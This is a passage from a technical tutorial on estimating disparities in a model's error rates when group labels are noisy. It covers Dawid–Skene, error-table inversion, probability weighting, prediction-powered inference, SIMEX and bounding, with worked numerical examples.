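To check whether label errors are related to the outcome, the evaluator splits the table by whether the model under test erred and computes sensitivity and specificity for each part. Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013) do the equivalent for a study of sudden infant death in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*. They compare mothers' reports of taking antibiotics in pregnancy with medical records, separately for mothers whose babies had died and for other mothers.

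The earlier example of underexposed photographs shows what the test can reveal. Of the 500 lighter-skinned people in that example, 100 were in underexposed images, and annotators labelled those 100 "darker".

| Lighter-skinned people | Mislabelled when the model was right | Mislabelled when the model erred |
|---|---|---|
| Well-exposed images | 0 of 380 | 0 of 20 |
| Underexposed images | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 |
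| All images | 70 of 450 (16%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The bottom row shows a strong link between the annotators' mistakes and the model's. The other rows show none, so exposure explains the whole link. If a link had remained among images with the same exposure, the evaluator would have to look for another cause, such as hairstyle or clothing.

The comparison has to be made among people who truly belong to the same group. If a model works worse on dark skin, then among people *labelled* darker it will err less often on those who are actually lighter-skinned, even if the labelling mistakes are independent.

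A random validation subset usually contains too few model errors to test whether annotators mislabel people more often when the model errs. Suppose they mislabel 10% of a group's members when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong. An evaluator would need about 200 correct cases and 200 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model errs on 5% of cases, a random sample would need 4,000 members of the group to include 200 errors. Evaluators can check fewer cases by oversampling the model's errors, then weighting them back to their true share when computing overall rates. Finding no significant difference with only 20 errors is weak evidence that none exists, since four mislabelled cases out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of 8% to 42%.

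Assuming a direction for the bias cannot replace the test, because studies have found bias in both directions. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, report that when algorithms guess race from names and addresses, their errors are often correlated with the outcome and generally make disparities look smaller. In the mortgage and car-insurance studies described earlier, such errors made disparities look larger.

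### When the reference labels are wrong too

Suppose annotators are right about 90% of people and the reference labels are right about 95%. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the labels agree in 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%, of cases, and the annotators look less accurate than they are. If the annotators also make every mistake in the reference labels, the labels agree in 95% of cases, and the annotators look more accurate than they are. An evaluator who knows only that the reference is imperfect cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

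Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated tests that made independent mistakes. They treated a laboratory culture test as perfect, although it missed 35% of infections. Four other tests had a true specificity of about 90%, but the estimates were at least 10 percentage points too low because many of the apparent false alarms were infections that the culture had missed.

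Shared mistakes are more likely when the reference labels are also guesses from the same picture. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained image and text model to estimate how many group labels are wrong. This measures how often two sets of guesses disagree, and both could be wrong about the same faces. The annotators' own majority vote is an even worse reference, because it counts any mistake that most of them share as correct.

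### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

Suppose two annotators have the same unknown accuracy, c, for both groups and make their mistakes independently. With only two groups, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = c² + (1 − c)²

If two annotators agree on 82% of cases, c is 90%, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. The equation has a second solution, 10%, which describes annotators who swap the groups 90% of the time. The evaluator cannot rule this out from the votes alone, and so has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

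If the annotators can differ in accuracy, 82% agreement is equally compatible with one who is always right and one who is right 82% of the time. A third annotator resolves this. For any two annotators,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2c₁ − 1) × (2c₂ − 1)

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 86% of cases, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. The left-hand side is then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives (2c₁ − 1)² = 0.81, so annotator 1 is right 95% of the time. The same method gives 90% for annotator 2 and 80% for annotator 3.

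Real annotators may also recognise one group better than the other, so the evaluator needs to estimate a sensitivity and a specificity for each annotator. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, explain when this is possible. One annotator is not enough, and two generally aren't either, because their votes give three independent proportions but there are five unknowns, including the group's share of the cases. Three annotators give seven proportions for seven unknowns. Two annotators can be enough if the evaluator can split the cases into two sets where the group's share differs but the annotators' error rates are the same, such as portraits that one studio took in two cities.

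Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for three or more annotators, originally for errors in patients' records. It estimates the annotators' error rates and each case's likely group together:

1. Start by setting each case's probability of belonging to group A to its vote share, the fraction of annotators who chose A.
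2. Average these probabilities to estimate A's share of the cases. Estimate each annotator's sensitivity and specificity by counting a case with a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a member and 0.3 of a non-member.
3. Recompute each case's probability. Multiply A's share by the chance that a member would get these votes, do the same for non-members, and divide the first product by the sum of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

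For example, suppose A makes up 10% of the cases and three annotators each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If two vote for A and one for B, the product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 for members of A and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 for non-members. Both equal 0.0081, so the case is equally likely to belong to either group, although a majority vote would put it in A.

The Dawid–Skene method can recover labels better than a majority vote. In one simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), annotators missed true members of a category more often than they wrongly included other items. With three annotators per item, Dawid–Skene labelled 88.1% of items correctly, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. Part of this advantage came from two simulated annotators who were wrong more often than right. In a version without them, where error rates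 did not depend on the category, the advantage was only 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

An evaluator with a few reference labels can combine them with Dawid–Skene. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of labelled video clips, fixed the labels of a trusted subset at their known values and started Dawid–Skene from each annotator's measured errors on that subset.

Dawid–Skene assumes that every case has one true group. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that this makes the method unsuitable when the disagreement itself is the information needed. If viewers disagree about the gender of a generated figure, the method treats some of them as mistaken, even though the figure may be ambiguous.

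### Mistakes that every annotator makes

If all annotators misread the same tenth of the images, they agree perfectly and Dawid–Skene estimates an error rate of zero. In practice the failure is usually less obvious. Suppose a tenth of the images look as if they show someone from the other group, and each annotator independently reports what an image seems to show 90% of the time. Any two annotators agree on 82% of the images, so Dawid–Skene estimates their accuracy at 90%. Their true accuracy is 82%, because they label 90% of the ordinary images correctly but only 10% of the misleading ones. Dawid–Skene would miss the racial bias that Cook and colleagues' raters shared for the same reason.

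Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods which assume independent judgements can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label as more annotators vote, if a bias persists. If the method takes each annotator to be 90% accurate, every additional vote for an answer multiplies the odds of that answer by nine, even if all the annotators are reacting to the same misleading cue.

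Annotators' votes provide no information about the true groups unless there is some limit on how their errors are related. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* for language models that label text, where any pattern of votes is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0% to 100%. Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. For example, if annotators label 18% of people "darker", and a validation study shows that their sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%, the true share is between 9% and 20%.

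Statistical checks are a poor way to detect shared mistakes. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by 40. The usual checks identified the correct pair in only 10–12% of the datasets and wrongly identified the other pair in 50–65%. With three annotators there is even less to check against, because the model needs all seven proportions to make its seven estimates.

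Several extensions of Dawid–Skene relax the independence assumption:

- **Difficult cases.** The GLAD model, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the case is. When β is near zero, even a good annotator can only guess. This suits a blurred face better than a misleading one, which would push good annotators towards the same wrong answer.
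- **Recorded causes.** *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) requires independence only among cases with the same recorded features, such as lighting. If dim light makes annotators err more often, but still independently, estimating error rates separately for dim and bright images solves the problem.
- **Hidden causes.** Keddie and colleagues give each case a hidden factor that raises or lowers the accuracy of several tests at once. They recommend this even when researchers are unsure whether errors are related, because it costs little precision. However, they had five tests and assumed that the culture test's errors were independent of the rest. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, warn that adding such relationships can leave too little information for a unique answer.
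- **Groups of annotators.** Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, let each annotator's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on age, gender, education and native language.

Liu and colleagues' approach, which models differences between groups of annotators, could be useful when annotators come from different countries, especially if each labels only a few images. In their data, native English speakers labelled 20.0% of Wikipedia comments as personal attacks, compared with 14.4% of the same comments for non-native speakers. In two simulations, modelling such group differences raised the share of correctly inferred labels by 1 to 1.4 percentage points over a method that treated each annotator separately. But the approach still assumes that annotators err independently once their individual biases are known, so it does not detect when an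 image misleads every group.

Even a small validation subset is useful when there are many annotators. It should include cases on which they all agree, because comparing their labels can't reveal a mistake they all made. If an evaluator checks 100 random unanimous cases and finds no mistakes, the error rate among such cases is unlikely to be above 4%.

### Borrowing error rates from another dataset

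An evaluator with no validation subset may be able to use error rates from another study's. Sensitivity and specificity are better choices than predictive values, which change whenever the groups' shares change. But using them assumes that the same kind of annotators would make the same mistakes on the new pictures. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* considers such an assumption plausible when the validation sample is drawn at random from the study itself, but more doubtful when it comes from outside.

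A difference in lighting alone can make an error estimate from one set of photographs wrong for another. Weir and colleagues compared Monk ratings of patients' skin in the clinic with ratings from whole-body photographs. The same person gave both ratings, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*. Ratings from photographs in ordinary white light were on average 0.70 of a shade lighter than those in the clinic, while ratings from photographs with polarising filters, which reduce glare, were 0.15 of a shade darker. Using the white-light error to correct the filtered ratings would therefore make labels that were already slightly too dark even darker. Agreement also depended on the part of the body. Under filtered light, the weighted kappa was 0.74 for the calf but 0.38 for the sole of the foot.

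Annotators matter as well, as the earlier comparison of students in Japan and the United States showed.

Error rates can also differ between datasets with the same lighting, camera and annotators, because people near the boundary between two groups are harder to classify and some datasets contain more of them. Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of people near the boundary and 2% of everyone else. They would mislabel about 5% of a dataset in which a tenth of the people are near the boundary, and 16% of one in which half are.

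Error rates borrowed from another dataset can be checked without reference labels. If annotators do better than chance, the share of people they put in a group cannot be lower than their false-positive rate, apart from sampling error. For example, if their specificity were 90%, as borrowed, they would put at least 10% of people in the group. If they put only 6% there, their specificity on the new dataset must be at least 94%, and the borrowed figure is wrong. Borrowed rates can pass this check and still be wrong. Even a few dozen local reference labels, drawn partly from the cases the model got wrong, are better evidence.

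## Correcting the estimated disparity

An evaluator who knows the error rate of the group labels can often remove some or all of the distortion in the estimated disparity. Every correction method assumes something about how the annotators' mistakes relate to the model's, and if that assumption is wrong, the correction can move the estimate further from the truth.

Two of the invented test sets from earlier help compare the methods. The first has 100 darker-skinned people, with a model error rate of 20%, and 900 lighter-skinned people, with an error rate of 5%. Annotators mislabel a random tenth of each group, which shrinks the measured gap from 15 percentage points to 7.3. The second has 500 people in each group, and the error rate is 10% for both. Annotators label everyone in an underexposed picture "darker", and the model errs more often on those pictures, so the measured gap is 8.3 points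 even though the true gap is zero.

### Inverting the error table

The people whom annotators put in a group are the true members they recognised plus the outsiders they wrongly included. Solving for the number of true members gives

true members = (guessed members − (1 − specificity) × everyone) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the annotators' mistakes are independent of the model's, the same formula also works for counts of model errors. In the first test set, annotators labelled 180 of the 1,000 people "darker", so the true number of darker-skinned people is (180 − 100) / 0.8, or 100. The model made 65 errors, of which 22.5 (in expectation) fell on people labelled "darker", so the true number of errors on darker-skinned people is (22.5 − 6.5) / 0.8, or 20. The model therefore erred on 20 of 100 darker-skinned people and 45 of 900 lighter-skinned people, which gives exactly the true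 error rates of 20% and 5%.

The method needs only the guessed labels, the model's results and the annotators' two error rates, which can come from another dataset if they also apply to this one. But the correction is very sensitive to specificity when the group is small. If the evaluator wrongly took specificity to be 95% instead of 90%, the model's corrected error rates would be 14.8% for darker-skinned people and 5.0% for lighter-skinned people, and a third of the gap would still be missing. An estimate of 90% based on 100 lighter-skinned people has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%. Across that interval, the corrected error rate for darker-skinned people ranges from 15.5% at 94% specificity to over 100% at 83%, which is impossible.

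*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating how much online content breaks a rule. If 0.1% of the content breaks the rule, and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. If the error rates are known, the inversion removes this bias exactly, but estimating such a small false-positive rate requires checking a very large number of items that do not break the rule.

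*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested the inversion on computer-generated faces, comparing automatic classifiers' guesses with crowdworkers' labels for about 9,000 images from each of two generators. According to the crowdworkers, 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2, were female. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of female faces and 98.3% of male ones gave a share of 61.0%. Inverting its error table gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1), or 63.8%. Across four classifiers, the inversion reduced the average error from 8.7% to 0.9% of the true share.

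The researchers measured the classifiers' error rates on real photographs, and the rates carried over well to generated images, probably because the generators were trained on similar portraits. The correction also matters for published results, because earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, all smaller than the 5% error that Teo and colleagues found with their most accurate classifier before correction.

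### Correction does not make a disparity easier to detect

Imana and colleagues use a related correction in their advertising audits. Platforms report only totals, so the researchers combine those totals with the known error rates of the race-guessing algorithm to solve for the overall delivery rate and the skew. They then work out how many Black and white users saw each advert. In their simulations, the correction revealed skew that an uncorrected audit would have missed.

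That result is too optimistic, because their significance test treats the corrected counts as if the platform had reported them. A correction that triples a gap also triples its random error, so the corrected gap is no more statistically significant than the uncorrected one. An auditor who ignores this will too often report skew where there is none. Imana and colleagues acknowledge not allowing for uncertainty in the error rates, but the problem would remain even if those rates were known exactly.

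If labelling errors are independent of the outcome, an evaluator who only wants to know whether a disparity exists can test the uncorrected gap. The test is valid because such errors only shrink the gap, though it may miss small disparities. The inversion is useful for estimating the disparity's size.

### When the inversion makes things worse

In the test set with underexposed pictures, annotators have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%. They label 600 people "darker", and 80 of the model's 100 errors fall on those people. The inversion gives the correct number of darker-skinned people, 500, but assigns them 75 errors, from (80 − 20) / 0.8. The corrected error rates are 15% for darker-skinned people and 5% for lighter-skinned people, so the correction widens a false gap from 8.3 points to 10.

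Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an exact formula for the measured gap that covers this case. With p and q as the shares of the two guessed groups that are labelled correctly, it is

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap + k₁ × d₁ + k₀ × d₀

The first term is the familiar shrinkage. The difference d₁ is the error rate of group members whom annotators recognised minus that of members they missed. The difference d₀ is the error rate of outsiders whom annotators wrongly included minus that of the other outsiders. The weights are k₁ = pm + (1 − q)(1 − m) and k₀ = (1 − p)(1 − a) + qa, where m is the share of members missed and a is the share of outsiders wrongly included.

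In the underexposure example, the true gap is zero and annotators miss nobody, so only the last term is left. The model errs on 30% of the mislabelled lighter-skinned people and 5% of the others, so d₀ is 25 points. The weight k₀ is one third, which gives the false gap of 8.3 points. Inverting the table undoes the shrinkage but enlarges the other two terms.

Farahat measured these terms in 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts, which a language model had labelled as remote or not. The outcome was pay, and the reference label was the employer's own entry. In the tenth of adverts where remote work was rarest, remote jobs paid 0.417 log points more than the others, but the model's labels gave a gap of only 0.141. Dividing by the shrinkage factor of about 0.6 raises this to 0.23, little more than half the true figure. Where remote work was most common, the true gap was 0.050 and the measured gap was −0.036.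 Rescaling would have made the measured gap more negative. The language model tended to miss remote jobs when a long advert mentioned remote work only once, and long adverts were usually for better-paid jobs.

One solution is to make separate tables of annotators' errors for the cases the model got wrong and the cases it got right. In the underexposure example, annotators' specificity is 40% on the model's errors and 84% on its successes. Inverting the first table gives (80 − 60) / 0.4, or 50, errors on darker-skinned people, and inverting the second gives 450 successes. The corrected error rate is 10% for both groups. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) extends the idea to any number of groups by replacing the single division with a separate matrix for each possible output of the tested model. It estimates the matrices from the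 guesses of several labelling models, so its results depend on how well the estimation handles mistakes those labelling models share.

### Weighting by the probability of membership

Some labelling methods give each person a probability of belonging to each group. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of using it. An evaluator can assign people to a group when their probability exceeds a threshold, leave out anyone who exceeds none, and average the outcome in each group. The alternative is to count everyone partly in each group:

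rate for group A = sum of (probability of A × outcome) / sum of (probability of A)

In the first lending example, where the lender approves everyone in a neighbourhood that is 70% group A and nobody in one that is 30% group A, majority labels exaggerated the gap. Weighting gives the true approval rates, which are 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70% for group A and 30% for group B.

Weighting works here because neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval. Chen and colleagues prove that in a large sample the bias of the weighted rate for a group is

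bias = − (average covariance of membership and outcome among people with the same predictors) / (the group's share of the population)

The predictors are whatever the probability is based on, here the neighbourhood. The covariance is positive if members of the group do better than neighbours from the other group. In the second lending example, B's approval rate is 10 points higher than A's within each neighbourhood. The covariance for A is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10), or −0.021, in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by A's share of one half and changing the sign gives a bias of +4.2 points for A, and B's bias is −4.2. The weighted gap is therefore 18.4 points, which is still too large but much closer to the true gap of 10 than the 46 points from majority labels.

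In the mortgage data, assignment by threshold overstated racial gaps in approval, while weighting understated them. An evaluator who gets different answers from the two estimators still needs evidence about the covariance to know which is closer to the true disparity.

### When vote shares can serve as probabilities

The vote share can be used as the probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that 60% of the people with a vote share of 60% really belong to the group. Raw vote shares usually are not calibrated. Suppose three annotators label each person in the first test set and make their mistakes independently. As in the Dawid–Skene example, someone with two votes out of three for "darker" has only a 50% chance of being darker-skinned, and someone with one vote has a chance of about 1%.

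Weighting by the raw vote shares would not improve the estimate in this case. On average, 90% of the votes for a darker-skinned person are "darker", compared with 10% for a lighter-skinned person, so the weighted error rate is (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 45) / 180, or 12.5%. One annotator's labels give the same rate, and adding annotators would not change it. The evaluator can instead use a validation subset to estimate what share of people with each vote count belongs to the group, and use those shares as weights.

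Correctly calibrated weights are not enough to recover the true gap of 15 points. They give error rates of 17.6% and 5.3%, a gap of 12.4 points. Because the model works worse on dark skin, among people with the same votes, those with darker skin have more model errors. This makes the covariance positive and the weighted gap too small.

Weighting assumes that the outcome is unrelated to the true group among cases with the same votes, while inversion assumes that the outcome is unrelated to the votes among cases in the same true group. If there is a real disparity and annotators sometimes make mistakes, the two assumptions cannot normally both hold.

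*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) describes an estimator that uses probabilities but fits the second assumption. The evaluator regresses the outcome on each person's calibrated probability, and the slope is the estimated gap. The estimator's bias is the average covariance of outcome and probability within each true group, divided by the variance of the probabilities. In the first test set, this covariance is zero and the slope is exactly 15 points. In the underexposure example, the slope is 10 points, the same false gap that inversion gives.

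Weighting can solve the underexposure problem if the evaluator records exposure and uses it as a predictor. Everyone in an underexposed picture then has a 50% probability of being darker-skinned, everyone else has the correct label, and the weighted error rate is 10% for both groups. Inverting a separate error table for the underexposed pictures would mean dividing by zero, because annotators give all of those pictures the same label.

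For race guessed from names and addresses, McCartan and colleagues developed BIRDiE. In a test on North Carolina voters whose race was on record, it reduced the bias by about 80% without changing the race probabilities. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area. This would fail if, for example, surnames also reflected national origin and the outcome differed by national origin within a race. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives the bias that results when the assumption fails, for groups defined by lists of surnames. This bias depends on how outcomes differ between people of the same race with different names, which an evaluator without race labels cannot observe.

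### Rankings

The choice between the two assumptions can also change the direction of the correction. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) shows this for ranked lists, such as recruitment search results. One of its measures is the chance that a random member of the first group ranks above a random member of the second, minus the chance of the reverse. A value of zero means neither group has an advantage.

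Suppose the groups are equal in size, 10% of each is mislabelled, and the measured disparity is 0.24. If the guess is unrelated to the ranking within each true group, the evaluator divides 0.24 by 0.8 (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) and gets 0.30. (With unequal groups, the formula also adjusts for the true and guessed group sizes.) If the true group is unrelated to the ranking once the guess is known, the evaluator multiplies by 0.8 instead and gets 0.19. The second assumption might hold if the ranking system used the guessed labels to rank people.

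Ghazimatin and colleagues also prove that no correction is possible without an assumption of this kind. Suppose a ranking places everyone labelled A above everyone labelled B. The labels may all be correct, which would make the ranking as unfair as possible. Or the labelling method may call everyone in the top half A, while the true groups are spread evenly through the ranking. The evaluator would see the same list and the same labels in both cases.

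They tested the division on authors from the book site Goodreads, ranked by number of fans, with gender guessed from first names and right about 90% of the time. They also tested it on English and German footballers ranked by market value, with nationality guessed from surnames and right 77% of the time. In both tests, the corrected measures were much closer to the values from the reference labels than the uncorrected ones. The multiplication also helped in most cases on two other datasets, but it did badly with one labelling model and with one measure on a small dataset. The evidence for the multiplication is weaker in any case, because the researchers had built the guessed labels into those rankings to make the assumption hold.

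In simulations, the corrected values became more erratic as the two groups' error rates approached a sum of one. When the rates sum to one, the guesses contain no information about the groups, and the correction divides by zero.

### Correcting with the validation subset

An evaluator who has reference labels for a random subset of the test set can correct the estimated disparity without making assumptions about how annotators and the model make mistakes. The evaluator computes the estimate from the guessed labels for the whole test set, uses the subset to measure how far the guesses put it off, and subtracts that error. This method is called prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). In each of that paper's demonstrations on real data, the confidence interval based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

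For a group's error rate, the correction applies to two averages. Let E be 1 if the model erred on a case and 0 otherwise. Let G be 1 if the reference label puts the person in the group, and g be 1 if the guess does. The true error rate is the average of E × G divided by the average of G. The evaluator knows E and g for everyone but G only in the subset, and so estimates

top = average of E × g over everyone + average of (E × G − E × g) over the subset

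bottom = average of g over everyone + average of (G − g) over the subset

and divides the first by the second.

In the underexposure example, the average of E × g for "darker" is 80 / 1,000, or 8%. In the subset, the expected difference between the reference and guessed versions is 5% − 8%, or −3 points, so the corrected top is 8% − 3 points, or 5%. The corrected bottom is 60% − 10 points, or 50%, which gives an error rate for darker-skinned people of 5 / 50, or 10%. For lighter-skinned people, the top is 2% + 3 points and the bottom is 40% + 10 points, which also gives 10%. The correction removes the false gap without the evaluator needing to know that exposure caused it.

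The price is a wider interval. With a random validation subset of 200 of the 1,000 people, the standard errors of the estimated gap are approximately:

| Estimate | Expected gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed labels, uncorrected | 8.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Reference labels in the subset alone | 0 | 4.2 points |
| Basic correction | 0 | 4.4 points |
| Tuned correction | 0 | 3.8 points |

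The basic correction is slightly worse than discarding the guesses, because the guesses are wrong on the pictures where the model makes many of its errors. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) explains that, for a simple average, the basic correction improves precision only if the correlation between guesses and reference values is high enough.

The tuned correction comes from Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*. It gives the guesses less weight when they are less informative, so in large samples it is never less precise than the subset alone. If the subset is a share s of the test set, its variance relative to the subset alone is

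1 − (1 − s) × r²

where r is the correlation between each case's influence on the estimate with reference labels and with guessed labels. Here s is 0.2 and r² is about 0.24, so the variance falls by 19%. The guesses for the whole test set are worth about as much as 47 extra reference labels.

Kluger and colleagues tested the method on data where the explanatory variables were guesses, as group labels are in a disaggregated evaluation. They related house prices to income, road density and night-time light, with the last two estimated from satellite images. In 10,000 simulations, each with 40,000 places and accurate measurements for 1,500 of them, the uncorrected estimate for night-time light was consistently too high. The corrected estimate was right on average and varied less than the estimate from the 1,500 places alone. The researchers compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which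 repeats the whole calculation on many samples drawn from the data with replacement.

The evaluator can estimate the gap much more precisely by checking a larger share of the model's errors than of its successes. In the underexposure example, checking all 100 errors and a random 100 of the 900 successes would reduce the standard error of the gap to about 2.1 points, with the same number of reference labels. Each checked success then needs a weight of nine in the subset averages.

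Farahat applied this kind of correction to the job adverts, sampling from both the adverts labelled remote and the rest. The estimated pay gap rose from 0.086 log points (about 9%) to 0.14 (about 15%), close to the 0.150 obtained from employers' entries. The model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers marked as remote. Checking only the adverts labelled remote would not have revealed this, because about 95% of those labels were correct according to the text. A simple random sample would have contained few of the missed jobs, since most adverts were for on-site jobs.

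The correction can only be as accurate as the reference labels. Farahat found inconclusive evidence that a reader who could see the salary judged remote status differently from one who could not. People who check group labels should therefore not know whether the model erred, and an evaluator who oversamples errors should mix them with successes. If the guesses come from a labelling model that was trained on the validation subset, the labelling model will look more accurate there than elsewhere, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the confidence intervals will then be too narrow.

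### Adding errors and extrapolating back

Simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX) uses a known error table without inverting it. The evaluator adds more labelling errors, measures how the gap changes, and extends the trend back to estimate the gap with no labelling errors.

Suppose a test set has 500 people in each group, the true gap is 15 points, and the annotators have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Their labels contain one round of errors, which reduces the measured gap to 12 points. The evaluator then flips a random 10% of the labels, which adds a second round of the same errors and reduces the gap to 9.6 points. A third round reduces it to 7.7. (In practice, the evaluator repeats each added round many times and averages the results.) Perfect labels would contain zero rounds of errors. Fitting a quadratic curve to the three measured gaps and extending it to zero rounds gives an estimate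 of 14.9 points, almost the true gap.

The result depends on the shape of the curve. In the first test set, where only a tenth of the people are darker-skinned, the gap goes from 7.3 to 4.7 to 3.3 points, and extending a quadratic curve back to zero error gives 11.2 instead of 15. When a group is small, the first few errors cause most of the shrinkage in the gap, so the true curve is steeper near zero than the later points suggest. Inverting the same error table gives 15.

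SIMEX also needs labelling errors to be independent of the outcome, as Kluger and colleagues point out, because the errors it adds are random. In the underexposure example, it widens the false gap from 8.3 points to 9.7. It is therefore a poor choice for a simple difference between two error rates, but it is more useful for complicated analyses, such as a regression with several attributes, where the evaluator can easily rerun the analysis with noisier labels but has no formula for the correction. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) presents a version that calculates the effect of the extra errors directly from the error table, so the evaluator does not need to generate noisy data or refit the model repeatedly.

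### Which method to use

| Situation | Method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator only needs to know whether a disparity exists, and labelling errors are independent of the model's | Test the uncorrected gap | The test may miss a small disparity |
| Good error rates are available, and labelling errors are independent | Invert the error table | A small mistake in specificity has a large effect on a small group |
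| Labelling errors are related to the model's, and error rates are known separately for its errors and successes | Invert a separate table for each | There may be too few checked model errors |
| Calibrated probabilities are available, and people with the same predictors have similar outcomes whatever their group | Weight by probability | A real disparity among people with the same predictors biases the result |
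| Calibrated probabilities are available, and labelling errors are independent | Regress the outcome on the probability | Errors related to the outcome can create a false gap |
| Part of the test set has reference labels, and nobody knows how the errors are related | Correct the full estimate with the validation subset | The interval is wide unless the subset includes enough model errors |
| Most of the test set has reference labels, or the guesses are very poor | Use the reference labels alone | Small groups may have too few cases |
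| The analysis is complicated, the error table is known and labelling errors are independent | SIMEX | The wrong curve gives the wrong answer |
| The error rates are unknown, or no assumption about them is credible | Report a range instead of a single corrected figure | The range may be too wide to settle the question |

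## Bounding the disparity when error rates are unknown

An evaluator without credible error rates for the labels can still calculate the smallest and largest disparities consistent with the data. The simplest method requires only an upper limit on the number of wrong labels.

### A bound worked by hand

Suppose annotators put 200 people in a small group and 800 in a large one, and the model errs on 30 and 48 of them. The measured error rates are 15% and 6%, a gap of 9 percentage points. The evaluator is confident that no more than 10 of the 200 people really belong to the large group, but does not know which ones. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are again invented.)

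The true gap is smallest if the model erred on all 10 mislabelled people. Moving them to the large group then leaves 20 errors among 190 people and 58 among 810, which is 10.5% against 7.2%, a gap of 3.4 points. The gap is largest if the model was right about all 10. The rates are then 30 out of 190 and 48 out of 810, which is 15.8% against 5.9%, a gap of 9.9 points. The true gap for these 1,000 people lies between 3.4 and 9.9 points, however the annotators' mistakes relate to the model's.

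The same reasoning gives the number of wrong labels that would erase the finding. The gap disappears when the small group's error rate equals the overall rate r, here 78 out of 1,000, or 7.8%. If k of the group's 30 errors belong to outsiders, this happens when

(30 − k) / (200 − k) = r, so k = (30 − 200r) / (1 − r) = 14.4 / 0.922 = 15.6

Sixteen wrong group labels, 8% of the small group, would be enough only if the model had erred on all 16 people. If the labelling mistakes were unrelated to the model's errors, 16 of them would barely change the measured disparity.

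Members of the small group whom the annotators missed are much less of a threat. To erase the gap, 185 of the 800 people would have to be missed members, and the model would have to be right on all of them. The evaluator should therefore use the first reference labels to check the 30 errors in the small group. Any outsiders left in the group after that check must be people on whom the model was right, so removing them would only raise the group's error rate. If the check finds 3 outsiders and there are no missed members among the 800, the gap is at least 7.4 points.

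Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, give a general formula for the largest possible gap in true or false positive rates. It uses each guessed group's size and rate, and the share of all cases wrongly placed in that group. If the 1,000 people above are all healthy patients, so that every model error is a false positive, the largest possible gap is 9.9 points and the smallest is 3.4. The formula requires that each guessed group have at least as many model errors as wrong group labels, and at least as many model successes. An evaluator can check this without reference labels for the test set.

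### When no case has both a group and an outcome

Sometimes an evaluator knows how accurate the annotators are only from another dataset, so no case has both a reference label and a result from the model under test. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study this situation for lenders and hospitals. One dataset contains outcomes and predictors of race, such as surname and neighbourhood, while the other contains race and the same predictors but no outcomes.

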